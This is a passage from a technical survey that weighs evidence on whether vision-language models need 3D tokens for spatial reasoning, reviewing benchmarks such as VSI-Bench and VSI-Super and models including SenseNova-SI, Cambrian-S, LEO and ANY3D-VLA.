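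With TRACE, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 52.6% to 60.2%. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the new format, since the older grid map reached 59.7% and a prompt that compares several lines of reasoning reached 58.9%. TRACE helped most with counting, where the score rose from 33.8% to 47.6%. Listing chairs one by one evidently helps, but a model would still score higher by always answering "2".

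The more informative experiment splits the work between two models. A describer watches the video and writes the description, and a reader answers from that text without seeing the video. When Gemini 3 Pro did both jobs it scored 52.3%, almost the same as when it answered directly from the video. The team then replaced each half with weaker Qwen2.5 models:

| Describer | Reader: Gemini 3 Pro | Reader: Qwen 72B | Reader: Qwen 7B |
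|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 36.1% | 31.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.7% | 29.1% | 25.2% |

The baseline used Qwen 72B as both describer and reader. Replacing the describer with a smaller Qwen model lowered the score by 2 points, while replacing the reader lowered it by 7. The team infers that the two models perceive 3D about equally well, but that the larger one reasons better.

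This counts against the idea that input tokens are the only bottleneck. In each row of the table, the readers get the same descriptions, so the differences between their scores can't come from the describer's tokens. With Gemini's descriptions, the best reader scores 23 points higher than the worst.

But the describer also matters a great deal. Compared with using Gemini in both roles, using Qwen 72B as the describer lowered the score by 16.2 points, while using it as the reader lowered the score by 11.4. The Qwen-only results are weak evidence because they are all below the 34.0% a model could get by always choosing the most common answers. The wording of the descriptions can matter too. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen describer paired with the 72B reader scored 14.7% overall and zero on counting, which looks more like a formatting failure than poor visual perception.

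The smaller Qwen describer may also do only slightly worse than the larger one because both receive the same kind of patch token. If those tokens limit what a model can tell about a room, a larger language model wouldn't improve the descriptions much. The experiment never changes the token format, so it can't rule this out. A direct test would train the same describer twice, once with patch tokens and once with 3D tokens, and give both sets of descriptions to the same reader.

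Camera movement seems to be one weak point. When the team left the camera's path out of Qwen 72B's descriptions, the average score fell from 31.1% to 29.2%, but scores rose from 33.2% to 37.2% on relative direction and from 23.5% to 29.4% on room size. The team suspects that the model estimates the path badly and that the errors mislead the reader. A separate network that recovers camera poses might fix this without changing the tokens.

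There is also evidence that spatial reasoning is harder for models from images than from text. The *CVT-Bench Results Dashboard* covers a test in which models must work out spatial relations from imagined viewpoints. Changing the viewpoint lowered scores by 15.6% on average. Four of the five models did better with the scene as text or as a graph of objects and relations than as an image. Those four lose some information when they work out the relations from an image, and better tokens might preserve it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got the highest score in the test, 93.5%, working from images.

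### Leading models since Li's essay

Li wrote in November 2025 that leading models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. VSI-Bench tests all three. The table compares two leading models from 2025 with the best result any of the 15 models in the 2024 study achieved without video. That no-video result is a fairly demanding stand-in for chance because it is the best of 15.

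| Task | Best blind score, 2024 | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 30.3% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Relative distance | 33.8% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Relative direction | 45.0% | 44.1% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Object size | 54.1% | 69.4% | 67.1% | 73.9% |
| Room size | 33.1% | 52.6% | 43.0% | 45.6% |

Li was about right on distances in metres, where o3 and Gemini barely beat a blind model. On orientation, her claim fits o3 but Gemini less well, especially after Gemini has written a description. Her claim doesn't hold for size or for judging which of several objects is closest. Specialised open models have since passed both. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 68.8% on the whole benchmark for one of them, SenseNova-SI.

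Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests the newest closed models on a different visual task. An AI agent gets about 20 photographs of an apartment and has to draw a floor plan with the right rooms, connections and relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments and can keep notes between them. Scores run from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 0.544, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

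Drawing a floor plan requires combining many views into one layout, which Gemini 1.5 Pro did very badly on its grid. "Rarely better than chance" is therefore out of date as a general description of leading models. But the test doesn't ask for distances in metres, the weakest point in the table above, and even people are far from a perfect score. Models may also be weaker at mental rotation. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page reports about 82% for people on a test that includes mental rotation and far lower scores for models, though those results don't include the newest models.

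Models score much higher on text puzzles. On the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. These puzzles state the spatial facts in words, so they test the reader's half of the TRACE experiment and provide no evidence about image tokens.

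## SenseNova-SI and Cambrian-S: more spatial data, the same tokens

VSI-Bench showed that models judged rooms badly, but not whether their tokens or their training caused the errors. Two projects from November 2025 help separate these explanations because both kept ordinary patch tokens and changed the training data. SenseNova-SI comes from SenseTime, and Cambrian-S comes from New York University and Stanford, with Li as a coauthor. Neither team trained a matched control with 3D tokens, so the results can show how much of the failure was due to missing data, but not whether a model with 3D tokens would have needed less data.

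### Eight million questions

Cai and colleagues started from the open models InternVL3 (in two sizes), Qwen3-VL, and Bagel, which can also generate images. They kept the architectures unchanged and trained each model for one pass over about 8.5 million question-answer pairs. About 0.6 million of these are general questions about pictures, and 3.3 million come from existing spatial datasets. They generated the other 4.5 million from 3D scans and other annotated recordings.

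The spatial questions cover five abilities: measuring sizes and distances, judging relations such as left and right, working out an object's shape from a partial view, taking another viewpoint, and combining several of these. Existing datasets had few questions about viewpoints, so the team concentrated on those. A model might have to find the same object in two pictures, work out how the camera moved between them, or describe the scene as someone standing elsewhere would see it. The example of three chairs in two frames required matching objects and working out the camera's movement.

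Many of the answers come from scans that record each object's position, so the model gets 3D information through its training targets. Good results would be evidence against the need for 3D tokens, but not against the need for 3D information.

In version 1.1 of SenseNova-SI, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 rose from 42.1% to 68.8% on VSI-Bench, where people score 79.2%. On MindCube, which gives a model a few views of a scene and tests it on the parts it can't see, the score rose from 41.5% to 85.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. Qwen3-VL started higher on VSI-Bench but gained less, going from 57.9% to 64.8%, while Bagel reached only 41.5%.

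At least one recent general model is still behind. *Space-X* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.1% on VSI-Bench on its own and 66.4% inside an agent system that selects stretches of video and keeps records of objects and events.

### Where the gains level off

Extra data helped less and less as the dataset grew, and Cai and colleagues doubt that data alone will bring models to human level. We would expect a ceiling if 3D tokens were necessary, but other limits, such as model size, could produce the same curve. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 gained about 31 points on VSI-Bench, more than the larger version did, but only 4 on MindCube, where the larger one gained 44. The team suspects the small model lacks the capacity to learn changes of viewpoint.

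The team also tried making the geometry explicit in text by training a model to track objects across frames and write down their positions in world coordinates before answering. This model scored 31.8%, against 40.6% for a version trained without written reasoning. The team found that long written reasoning about space tends to contradict itself.

Part of SenseNova-SI's gain comes from better guessing. Without images, it scores 52.5% on MindCube, compared with 39.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for random answers. Its training data included MindCube's training questions, so it could learn their patterns. Still, adding the images raises its score by another 33 points. An earlier model trained on MindCube scored 51.7% with images and 50.7% without, so it had apparently learned little except the patterns.

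With 32 frames per video, SenseNova-SI scores 5.9 points lower on the debiased version of VSI-Bench than on the original, and Cambrian-S scores 8.0 points lower. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that SenseNova-SI relies less on shortcuts. The difference between the models is smaller with 128 frames, where SenseNova-SI loses 6.6 points and Cambrian-S loses 7.6.

### Cambrian-S and its smaller dataset

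*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller dataset, VSI-590K, with 590,667 questions about 5,963 videos and 44,858 still images. Most answers come from 3D scans or simulated homes. For ordinary web and robot videos, the team used VGGT to estimate 3D points in single frames and generated questions from those points. Scanned real videos helped most, followed by simulated scenes and then the frames with estimated labels.

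The final training stage, which mixed VSI-590K with general videos, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's VSI-Bench score from 35.7% to 67.5%. The model outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three weaknesses that Li named: absolute distance (50.5% against 34.9%), relative direction (76.2% against 47.8%) and room size (72.2% against 42.8%).

Cambrian-S did this with coarse tokens. It reduces each 384 by 384 frame to 64 tokens, so each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, nearly three times the area covered by a token in Qwen2.5-VL. Patch size was therefore probably not the main thing holding earlier models back on these questions.

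The score on the debiased test was 59.9%, about 8 points lower. Another model, which had learned only to connect an image encoder to a language model and had no practice answering questions about pictures, rose from 21.4% to 57.2% after training on VSI-590K. That rise also suggests that part of the gain came from learning the usual answers to familiar questions.

Route planning is a better test of learning, because VSI-590K contains no route questions. Cambrian-S scored 41.8% on route planning, compared with 28.4% for always choosing the most common answer. Training on questions about layout, such as direction and relative distance, did carry over to routes. In a separate experiment, removing those questions cut the route score from 36.6% to 27.3%.

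### How far the gains generalise

Cai and colleagues ran both models on the same set of benchmarks. MMSI-Bench consists of questions that experts wrote by hand, each about several images. BLINK tests basic visual perception, 3DSR tests positions and orientations in natural photographs, and SITE combines more than thirty datasets. EmbSpatial contains questions about scenes from a first-person view.

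| Test | Guessing | InternVL3-8B | After SenseNova-SI training | Cambrian-S-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34.0% | 42.1% | 68.8% | 62.9% | 79.2% |
| MindCube | 33.0% | 41.5% | 85.7% | 37.9% | 94.5% |
| MMSI-Bench | 25.0% | 28.0% | 43.3% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| BLINK | 38.1% | 53.5% | 63.9% | 37.9% | 95.7% |
| 3DSR | 45.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 45.0% | 95.7% |
| SITE | 0.0% | 41.1% | 47.7% | 36.1% | 67.5% |
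| EmbSpatial | 25.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 72.8% | 90.3% |

Cambrian-S scores close to chance on four of the seven tests. Its training made it good at answering questions about videos of rooms, but little of that skill seems to have carried over to other formats. The exact scores depend on the set-up. For example, Yang and colleagues report 54.8% on 3DSR for the same model.

SenseNova-SI generalises better, as one would expect from its broader data, but its gains shrink on less familiar questions. It gained 44 points on MindCube, whose training questions it had seen, 15 on the handwritten MMSI-Bench and 7 on SITE, but lost 4 on EmbSpatial. It still scores 54 points below people on MMSI-Bench, so its success on VSI-Bench doesn't mean it has general spatial intelligence.

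Some evidence suggests that spatial training transfers to other tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on matching first-person and outside views of the same activity, it improved at finding paths through mazes and answering questions about camera positions. Without any robot training, SenseNova-SI also controlled a simulated robot arm better than InternVL3. On instructions with spatial language, it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for InternVL3 and 37.5% for GPT-4o. With more help identifying objects, the rates were 33.3%, 20.8% and 45.8%, respectively.

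*SpaCE* (Costa, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such training generalises. An explicit 3D representation reduces a scene to fewer numbers, so a model needs fewer examples to learn from it, but the simplification introduces errors that more data can't remove. The theory therefore predicts that explicit 3D works better than implicit reasoning from images only when data is limited. The paper puts the crossover near 100,000 examples. Both VSI-590K and SenseNova-SI's dataset are much larger than that, which would favour patch tokens.

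This prediction deserves little weight. The formula for the crossover gives only proportions, so it can't yield a figure such as 100,000 by itself. The formula also seems to conflict with the proof sketch. In the sketch, a more detailed 3D representation has smaller permanent errors, so it should keep its advantage for longer, but in the formula the crossover comes sooner. The experiments also list the theory's upper bound among the trained models and give it a learning curve, though a bound can't be trained.

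Costa and colleagues also compare eight methods on familiar and unfamiliar data, though not SenseNova-SI or Cambrian-S. All eight score 9.5 to 11.6 points lower on the unfamiliar data. SpatialReasoner, which uses explicit 3D representations, drops about as much as the methods that rely on more training data. Costa and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they chose the unfamiliar data, so the table of benchmarks above is better evidence on generalisation.

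### VSI-Super: hours of video

Yang and colleagues built a second benchmark, VSI-Super, to test whether models can keep track of what they see over hours of video. For the recall task, annotators edited an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a room tour. They then joined the tour to others to make a video lasting 10 minutes to 4 hours. The model is given four possible orders for the places where the bear appeared and has to pick the right one. In the counting task, the model watches VSI-Bench videos joined together and has to give the total number of, say, chairs in all the rooms.

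Cambrian-S received one frame per second. Its recall fell from 38.3% on 10-minute videos to 6.0% on hour-long videos and 0.0% on longer ones. Its counting score was 0.6% on 10-minute videos and zero on anything longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall at an hour but only 10.9% on counting, and two-hour videos exceeded its limit of about a million tokens.

A model that had only forgotten what it saw could still guess among the four options and score about 25%, so one that scores 0.0% on recall must have stopped producing usable answers. The amount of input is a likely reason. At 64 tokens per frame, an hour of video is 230,400 tokens, and Cambrian-S was trained on sequences of at most 16,384. Cambrian-S argues that context length isn't the whole problem, because performance is also poor on 10-minute videos, but those still contain 38,400 tokens, more than twice the training maximum.

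Counting is also difficult because the totals are large. Gemini's answers stayed small however many objects there were. If a tour contains 30 chairs and a model answers 10, the error is 67% and the score is zero. A model trained mostly on single rooms may have learned that the answer is usually small.

### Using surprise to decide what to remember

The remedy in Cambrian-S leaves the patch tokens unchanged. It adds a small network, trained along with the rest of the model, that predicts the features of the next frame. As the model processes a video, it compares each prediction with the frame that arrives. The difference, called surprise, is small during a slow pan across a wall and large when the camera enters a new room or a teddy bear appears on the stove.

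For recall, the system halves the tokens stored for each unsurprising frame before moving it into long-term memory. When the memory is full, the system drops or merges the least surprising frames. A typical limit is 32,768 tokens, enough for 512 uncompressed frames. To answer a question, the system retrieves the stored frames that best match it.

For counting, a surprising frame marks the start of a new segment. The model counts the chairs in the segment that just ended and then clears its memory. The system adds up the counts at the end. If three rooms contain 4, 2 and 5 chairs, the model never has to produce a number above 5, although the total is 11.

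| Task and method | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 240 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain Cambrian-S | 38.3% | 35.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recall, surprise-driven memory | 45.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Counting, plain Cambrian-S | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Counting, surprise-driven segments | 40.6% | 42.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% | not tested |

Prediction error worked better on both tasks than measuring how much each frame differs from the previous one. Learning to predict slightly reduced performance on short videos, lowering the VSI-Bench score from 67.5% to 66.1%.

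### What the long-video tests measure

*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that the recall task is much easier than it looks. Its baseline uses only SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text. The baseline processes each frame separately, keeps the four that best match "teddy bear", compares them with the places in the answer options and picks the best-fitting order. It scored 98.3% on 10-minute videos and about 95% on 4-hour ones.

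The Cambrian-S team replied that the baseline's method is like using a search function to find a phrase in a long document, because it has the question while it processes the video. VSI-Super is meant to test whether a model can remember things without having the question in advance. That is a fair defence of the benchmark as a memory test, but the baseline still shows that features of flat images contain nearly everything the recall task needs, so three-dimensional tokens could hardly add much.

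Udandarao and colleagues also tested the counting method by repeating the same 10-minute video several times. The number of different chairs stays the same, but the system's count grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats. Its score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% after two repeats and to zero after five. It scored 35.0% on ordinary hour-long videos, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The method assumes that every new segment is a new room, which is always true in VSI-Super. The Cambrian-S team acknowledged this limitation.

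This is the problem of the middle chair on a larger scale, since the system has to recognise when it has returned to a room. A memory organised by location would help, whether it stored 3D tokens or posed frames.

### Tokens or memory

Much of the failure on short videos evidently came from a lack of suitable training data, because models using the same kind of token scored far higher after spatial training. They still failed on long videos after that training. On VSI-Super, this looks mostly like a memory problem, since changing only what the system stores and when it counts objects improved results greatly.

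*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 442 unedited videos averaging 39 minutes, from places such as shops, streets and stations. The questions cover the order of places and objects, the number of objects and the direction of camera movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 34.5% and Cambrian-S at 34.2%. A version of Cambrian-S trained to predict the next frame did no better, scoring 32.9% when it received the video as a stream.

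Average scores fell from 35.0% on videos under 10 minutes to 26.3% on those over two hours. This may be partly because most models received 128 frames regardless of length, and so missed more of the longer videos. In a 39-minute video, 128 frames is one every 18 seconds, which makes it very hard to tell which way the camera was moving at a given moment, whatever the token format.

One comparison does suggest a problem with memory. Cambrian-S scored 50.7% at ordering objects by their first appearance, but 30.0% at ordering them by their last. Gu and colleagues conclude that models register objects but don't update what they have stored. They also report that models fail to recognise a place from a different angle, but their evidence is drops of about one point in scores that were already near the 25% expected from guessing.

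*Spatial-TTT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the memory more thoroughly. It keeps patch tokens but replaces three quarters of the language model's attention layers. The new layers combine attention to recent frames with a small network whose weights change as the video plays, to store a compressed record of earlier frames. In Gu and colleagues' test, the model scored 35.9% on counting, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's best score of 38.2%, but only 27.9% overall. It also had extra training in describing whole scenes, so its results can't isolate the effect of the memory.

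*LongSpace* (2026) combines an explicit long-term memory with features that carry 3D geometry. On its own long-video benchmark, it beat Cambrian-S by 8.7 points and VLM-3R by 9.0. VLM-3R adds geometry tokens to its image tokens, but it did no better than Cambrian-S, which lacks that geometric information. The two models differ in other ways too, but this result fits the view that better geometry in the tokens isn't enough to make a model remember. *LongSpace* reports that explicit memory helps most when the evidence appears much earlier in the video.

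## Point clouds and 3D scenes as direct input to language models

The most literal way to follow Li's proposal is to give a language model tokens made from 3D data. Researchers have built such models since 2023, mostly to answer questions about scanned rooms. If 3D tokens help, these models should beat similar ones that take only images as input. Some do, but tests also show that several of the 3D models get many answers right without using the 3D data.

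### From a scan to tokens

A system first gets points by inverting the pinhole formula for every pixel with a measured or estimated depth. It then uses each frame's camera pose to put all the points into one set of room coordinates. Thirty-two frames of 448 by 448 pixels give up to 6.4 million points, many on the same surfaces.

The system then sorts the points into groups, such as the cells of a grid, the neighbours of a few hundred chosen points, or whole objects. An encoder network turns each group into a vector. A learned matrix or small network converts these vectors to the length used by the language model, which receives them in one sequence with the text. In *Scenes as Tokens* (2025), the sequence consists of scene tokens, an optional token for something the user has pointed out, and the written instructions.

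Grouping by object needs the fewest tokens, but if the software that separates the objects misses a chair, the language model gets no tokens for it. Grid cells avoid this problem but need many more tokens.

### What the cells cost

A room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres contains 100 × 100 × 60 = 600,000 cells with 5-centimetre sides. The floor, ceiling and walls cover 110 square metres, or about 44,000 cells, and furniture adds some more. Storing only occupied cells therefore removes roughly nine tenths of the tokens. The fraction removed grows with finer detail, because halving the side length multiplies the number of surface cells by about four and the total number of cells by eight.

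Even the surface cells are too many for a language model, so practical systems compress them further. *P3-VLM* (Halacheva, Zaech and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose encoder can produce more than 10,000 cell vectors for a room. The model averages neighbouring cells to leave at most 2,048 vectors, then uses attention to condense these into 128 tokens chosen to suit the question and 8 that summarise the room. If the question refers to a particular spot, one more token describes it.

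| Input | Tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5-centimetre cell in the room | 600,000 | 360 billion |
| Cells on the floor, ceiling and walls | 44,000 | 1.9 billion |
| 32 video frames at 256 tokens each | 8,192 | 67 million |
| P3-VLM after averaging | 2,048 | 4.2 million |
| P3-VLM's input to the language model | 137 | 19 thousand |

A 3D scene compressed this much takes much less compute to process than video. But each of the 136 task and summary tokens can mix information from the whole room, so they are 3D tokens only in a loose sense. The compression also has to keep the information needed to answer the question, just as merging image patches does.

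### 3D-LLM and LEO

*3D-LLM* (Hong, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first language models to take 3D scenes as direct input. The system renders a scanned scene from several viewpoints, runs an ordinary image encoder on the renderings and attaches the resulting features to points in space. It adds an encoding of each point's three coordinates, and a small network condenses the points into a fixed number of tokens. These 3D tokens therefore get much of their content from 2D images. The model's vocabulary also includes extra words for box coordinates, so it can answer with a location.

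In a comparison close to a matched control, the team also trained versions of the same pretrained models on features from several images instead of 3D points. On ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, the model built on BLIP-2 answered exactly right 20.5% of the time with 3D input and 13.6% with images. With Flamingo as the base model, the scores were closer, at 20.4% and 18.8%, though on a different test they were 58.6% and 41.6%. When the models had to break a household task into steps, 3D input made little difference.

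These results suggest that 3D input helped, but the 3D versions also received information about depth and camera position that the image versions lacked, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of this information from that of the token format. Hong and colleagues suspect that the image versions did worse because features from separate views are "disorganized". Attaching camera poses to the patches might also have solved that problem.

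LEO, from *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023), groups points by object and gives each object one token. A room with 40 objects takes only 40 tokens, and three identical chairs get three tokens however many frames they appear in, so a model that used these tokens properly could easily count the chairs. LEO is trained on robot navigation and manipulation as well as questions and captions.

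### Kyvo's list of objects

*Aligning Text, Images and 3D Structure Token-by-Token* (Sahoo, Tibrewal and Gkioxari) describes Kyvo, a more recent model that represents a scene as a list of objects with their shapes, positions and orientations. The same transformer processes these lists, images and text, so it can turn a picture into a 3D scene or the reverse.

Kyvo encodes a shape from a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, about 20,000 of them occupied. A learned compressor reduces these to an 8 × 8 × 8 grid of vectors and replaces each of the 512 vectors with the nearest entry in a codebook of 8,192. This takes about 40 times fewer tokens, but a room with 30 objects would still need 15,360 tokens for the shapes alone, nearly twice as many as the 32-frame clip. Describing objects by type and position takes far fewer tokens. Kyvo gives each coordinate value its own token instead of spelling out its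 digits, which cut the average scene description from 271.4 tokens to 93.2.

Kyvo's accuracy depends heavily on the size of its coordinate steps. The team tested it on pictures of simple shapes, scoring how well its predicted list of objects matched the true one. Steps of 0.05 units gave a score of 0.92. Steps of 0.5 were too coarse and gave 0.24, while steps of 0.005 gave 0.57 because each value then appeared too rarely in training. A model can evidently fail with 3D tokens because of how its coordinates are encoded. Starting from a pretrained language model also raised the score from 0.63 to 0.92.

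Kyvo is weaker at answering questions. Given both an image and the 3D scene, it answered 49.8% correctly, compared with 43.0% for a strategy based on the most frequent answers. The main ablations change how the model encodes the scene and how it is trained, but don't include a matched control that answers from the image alone. They are therefore useful for designing 3D tokens but don't show that a model needs them.

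### Swapping points, pictures and text

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Point, the Vision and the Text* whether point clouds improve spatial reasoning. They represented the same scanned rooms as point clouds, as 64 video frames, and as text listing each object's category, location, size and appearance. They later updated the study with newer models.

Models can often guess the answers to existing questions from the wording alone, because some objects nearly always appear in the same arrangement. The team therefore turned each relation in ScanQA into four questions, which balances the objects and directions in the answers. If a lamp is to the left of a bed, the four questions are where the lamp is relative to the bed, where the bed is relative to the lamp, what is to the left of the bed, and what is to the right of the lamp.

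They then gave five 3D language models six combinations of input, plus a version with all scene information removed. The table shows how many individual questions each model answered correctly. For LEO and LL3DA, "images" can mean only the colours of the points.

| Input | 3D-LLM | LEO | LL3DA | Chat-Scene | Chat-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the scene | 27.3% | 21.7% | 7.9% | 28.8% | 23.9% |
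| Text | 14.1% | 31.5% | 19.3% | 47.3% | 41.4% |
| Images | 34.2% | 25.2% | 4.5% | 35.3% | 23.9% |
| Images and text | 14.1% | 33.5% | 23.4% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Points | 28.5% | 35.9% | 24.3% | 27.0% | 23.4% |
| Points and images | 35.2% | 43.5% | 24.1% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| Points, images and text | 14.3% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 47.2% | 41.2% |

3D-LLM, Chat-Scene and Chat-3D hardly used their coordinates. Removing the point cloud changed their scores by less than two points, and Chat-3D did no better with both the point cloud and images than with neither. LEO and LL3DA, by contrast, lost 18 and 20 points. That doesn't prove that they used the coordinates to work out where things were, because a point cloud also reveals an object's shape, which a model needs to recognise a chair.

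Chat-Scene and Chat-3D scored much higher when given only text than when given their usual input. On ScanQA, Chat-Scene's score rose from 40.3% to 55.5%. But the text included locations and sizes taken from the 3D scan, so the models still received 3D information. The text also named every object, which makes questions like "What is to the left of the bed?" much easier to answer.

Two image-based models trained on 3D scenes had the highest group average, answering all four questions about a relation correctly 11.3% of the time. The five point-cloud models averaged 6.3%, and the best of them, LEO, scored 11.2%. General models given images but not trained on 3D scenes averaged 5.5%, though Gemini 3 Flash reached 9.2%, and text-only models averaged 3.5%. Video-3D-LLM, one of the two leading image-based models, adds 3D positions to its video features, so it had 3D information without point-cloud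 tokens.

A separate set of multiple-choice questions asked for an object's coordinates. 3D-LLM got 24.2% right and Chat-Scene 23.4%. LEO got 0.3%, but 99% of its responses were irrelevant to the question, so the score mainly shows that LEO couldn't handle the format.

Zhang and colleagues also found that LEO's attention was highest on the first few object tokens, even after they shuffled the objects. Hiding those tokens did not lower its accuracy on the relation questions by more than 0.1 points. The language model evidently treated the start of the sequence differently, regardless of which objects were there.

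The team didn't retrain each model without points, so the study has no strictly matched control. A model that ignores its coordinates might have learned to use them with different training.

### Learning to ignore the scene

In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained LEO and Chat-Scene on only the text of SQA3D, a benchmark that describes where a person is standing in a scanned room and asks about the surroundings. LEO scored 50.6% without 3D input and 52.2% with it. Chat-Scene scored 51.4% and 57.2%. If a model can answer half the questions from the wording alone, training does little to make it learn what its 3D tokens mean.

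The team then removed the questions that both a model and its blind version had answered correctly, and those that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. LEO's score fell to 19.1%. Part of this fall is automatic, because the filter deleted only questions that some model had answered correctly, and LEO was one of those models. In a second, more convincing test, the team kept the person in the same place, turned them to face four different directions and changed the correct answers to match. LEO answered at least one of the four versions correctly in 46.9% of cases, but all four in only 0.4%.

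The new training gave more weight to answers to which the blind model had assigned low probability. LEO's score on the filtered questions rose from 19.1% to 29.3%, and Chat-Scene's rose from 22.1% to 33.9%. Attention to the 3D tokens also increased in both models. Since the tokens were the same, they must have contained useful information that the models did not use after ordinary training. The gain may be partly specific to this test, though, because its filter removed many of the questions on which the usual guess was right. On the original SQA3D, LEO's score fell by four points.

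Halacheva and colleagues found another shortcut in the boxes that many systems use to mark objects. A box's size and position can reveal what the object is. For example, a tall, thin box that starts at the floor is probably a door. A language model that received only an object's box, with no view of the scene, named the object correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% when it received a single point instead. LEO scored 45.1% with its point-cloud encoder and 44.2% when the team replaced the encoder's features with box sizes and positions. LEO may well have benefited from 3D tokens, since a box is also a 3D description of an object, but it gained almost nothing from the detailed shape.

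### Newer models that report gains

The shortcuts might be a fault of the early models. *Point Cloud as a Foreign Language for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (Paul, Patterson and Bouguila, 2026) removes the pretrained 3D encoder. Its model, SAGE, picks 512 points spread over an object and groups each with 81 neighbours. The cloud has about 8,000 points, so each point belongs to about five groups on average. A small network turns the groups into vectors, which SAGE replaces with entries from a codebook of 8,192, much as Kyvo does.

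SAGE processes an input in 100 milliseconds, compared with 239 for PointLLM, which uses a pretrained encoder. GPT-4 also rated SAGE's descriptions of objects higher, 49.1 against 44.9. The two models had nearly the same training, so this is a reasonable test of removing the encoder. It doesn't show whether 3D tokens work better than image patches, because the main experiments don't train the same model on images in the same way. LLaVA, an image model, scored 46.7, higher than PointLLM. SAGE also describes single objects, so these results are only weak evidence about rooms, routes or distances.

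P3-VLM is a better test of scenes. It takes Gaussian splats as input and is asked to name and describe whatever is at a given point. It named 52.1% of objects correctly, compared with 33.1% and 29.3% for two earlier models retrained to take points. A version with a point-cloud encoder instead of splats named 58.1% correctly but did slightly worse on general questions about rooms.

Halacheva and colleagues report a matched baseline with the same 3D encoder and language model, which scored 39.8%. The baseline lacks their new ways of selecting and compressing 3D features, so it tests those methods rather than 3D input against 2D. In a more useful comparison, they removed the 3D position encoding from the compression stage, and the score for naming objects fell from 52.1% to 47.9%, while the SQA3D score fell from 51.8% to 46.6%. Positions in the room evidently helped. Still, 51.8% is only about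 a point above the blind version of LEO, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model understands a room.

The best-controlled comparison comes from robotics. In *ANY3D-VLA*, Fan, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a robot arm from images and an instruction. They tested five kinds of visual input in a simulator, keeping the rest of the model and the training the same. In each of 95 scenes, the robot had to pick up a named object from a cluttered table.

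| Visual input | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches only | 45.3% | 72.6% |
| Patches plus features from a depth-estimation network | 55.8% | 78.9% |
| Patches plus features from VGGT | 46.3% | 78.9% |
| Patches plus exact depth, encoded as a second image | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| Patches plus features from a point cloud | 61.1% | 80.0% |

The point cloud raised first-attempt success by about 15 scenes out of 95 compared with patches alone. Most of that gain seems to come from depth information, because the exact depth image raised it by 11. The last two rows of the table use the same depth measurements in different formats, so they are the closest thing so far to a matched control for 3D structure. With the point cloud, the model succeeded on about four more scenes than with the depth image, a gap small enough to be chance. The point cloud also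 had its own pretrained encoder, so the format wasn't the only difference.

The winning system averages the features of all the points that fall within each image patch and adds the result to that patch's token as a correction, so it doesn't use 3D tokens in the strict sense. With point-cloud features alone, first-attempt success was 44.2%, no better than with patches. That robot grasped something 91.6% of the time but often picked up the wrong object. In this experiment, the model evidently got the meaning of the scene from the patches and its geometry from the points.

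### Scarce 3D data and reconstructed points

All these projects face a shortage of training data. Hong and colleagues noted that image-and-text models begin to show "signs of life" only after about half a billion images. Their own collection had 300,000 3D-language examples, generated with ChatGPT's help. One of its main sources, ScanNet, contains only about 1,000 indoor scenes. *LLaVA-3D* (2024) still describes 3D datasets as scarce compared with 2D ones, and Sahoo and colleagues say that to generalise to new kinds of scene, Kyvo would need larger datasets than are readily available.

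3D tokens are at a disadvantage even if they are a good format. An image encoder brings knowledge from billions of pictures, while a new 3D format may have no pretrained encoder at all. Like 3D-LLM, *Scenes as Tokens* worked around this by taking features from an image encoder and placing them in space. A fair comparison would need 3D and 2D encoders with similar amounts of pretraining, which may be impossible for now. The weak results of the early models therefore don't show that 3D tokens would fail with more data.

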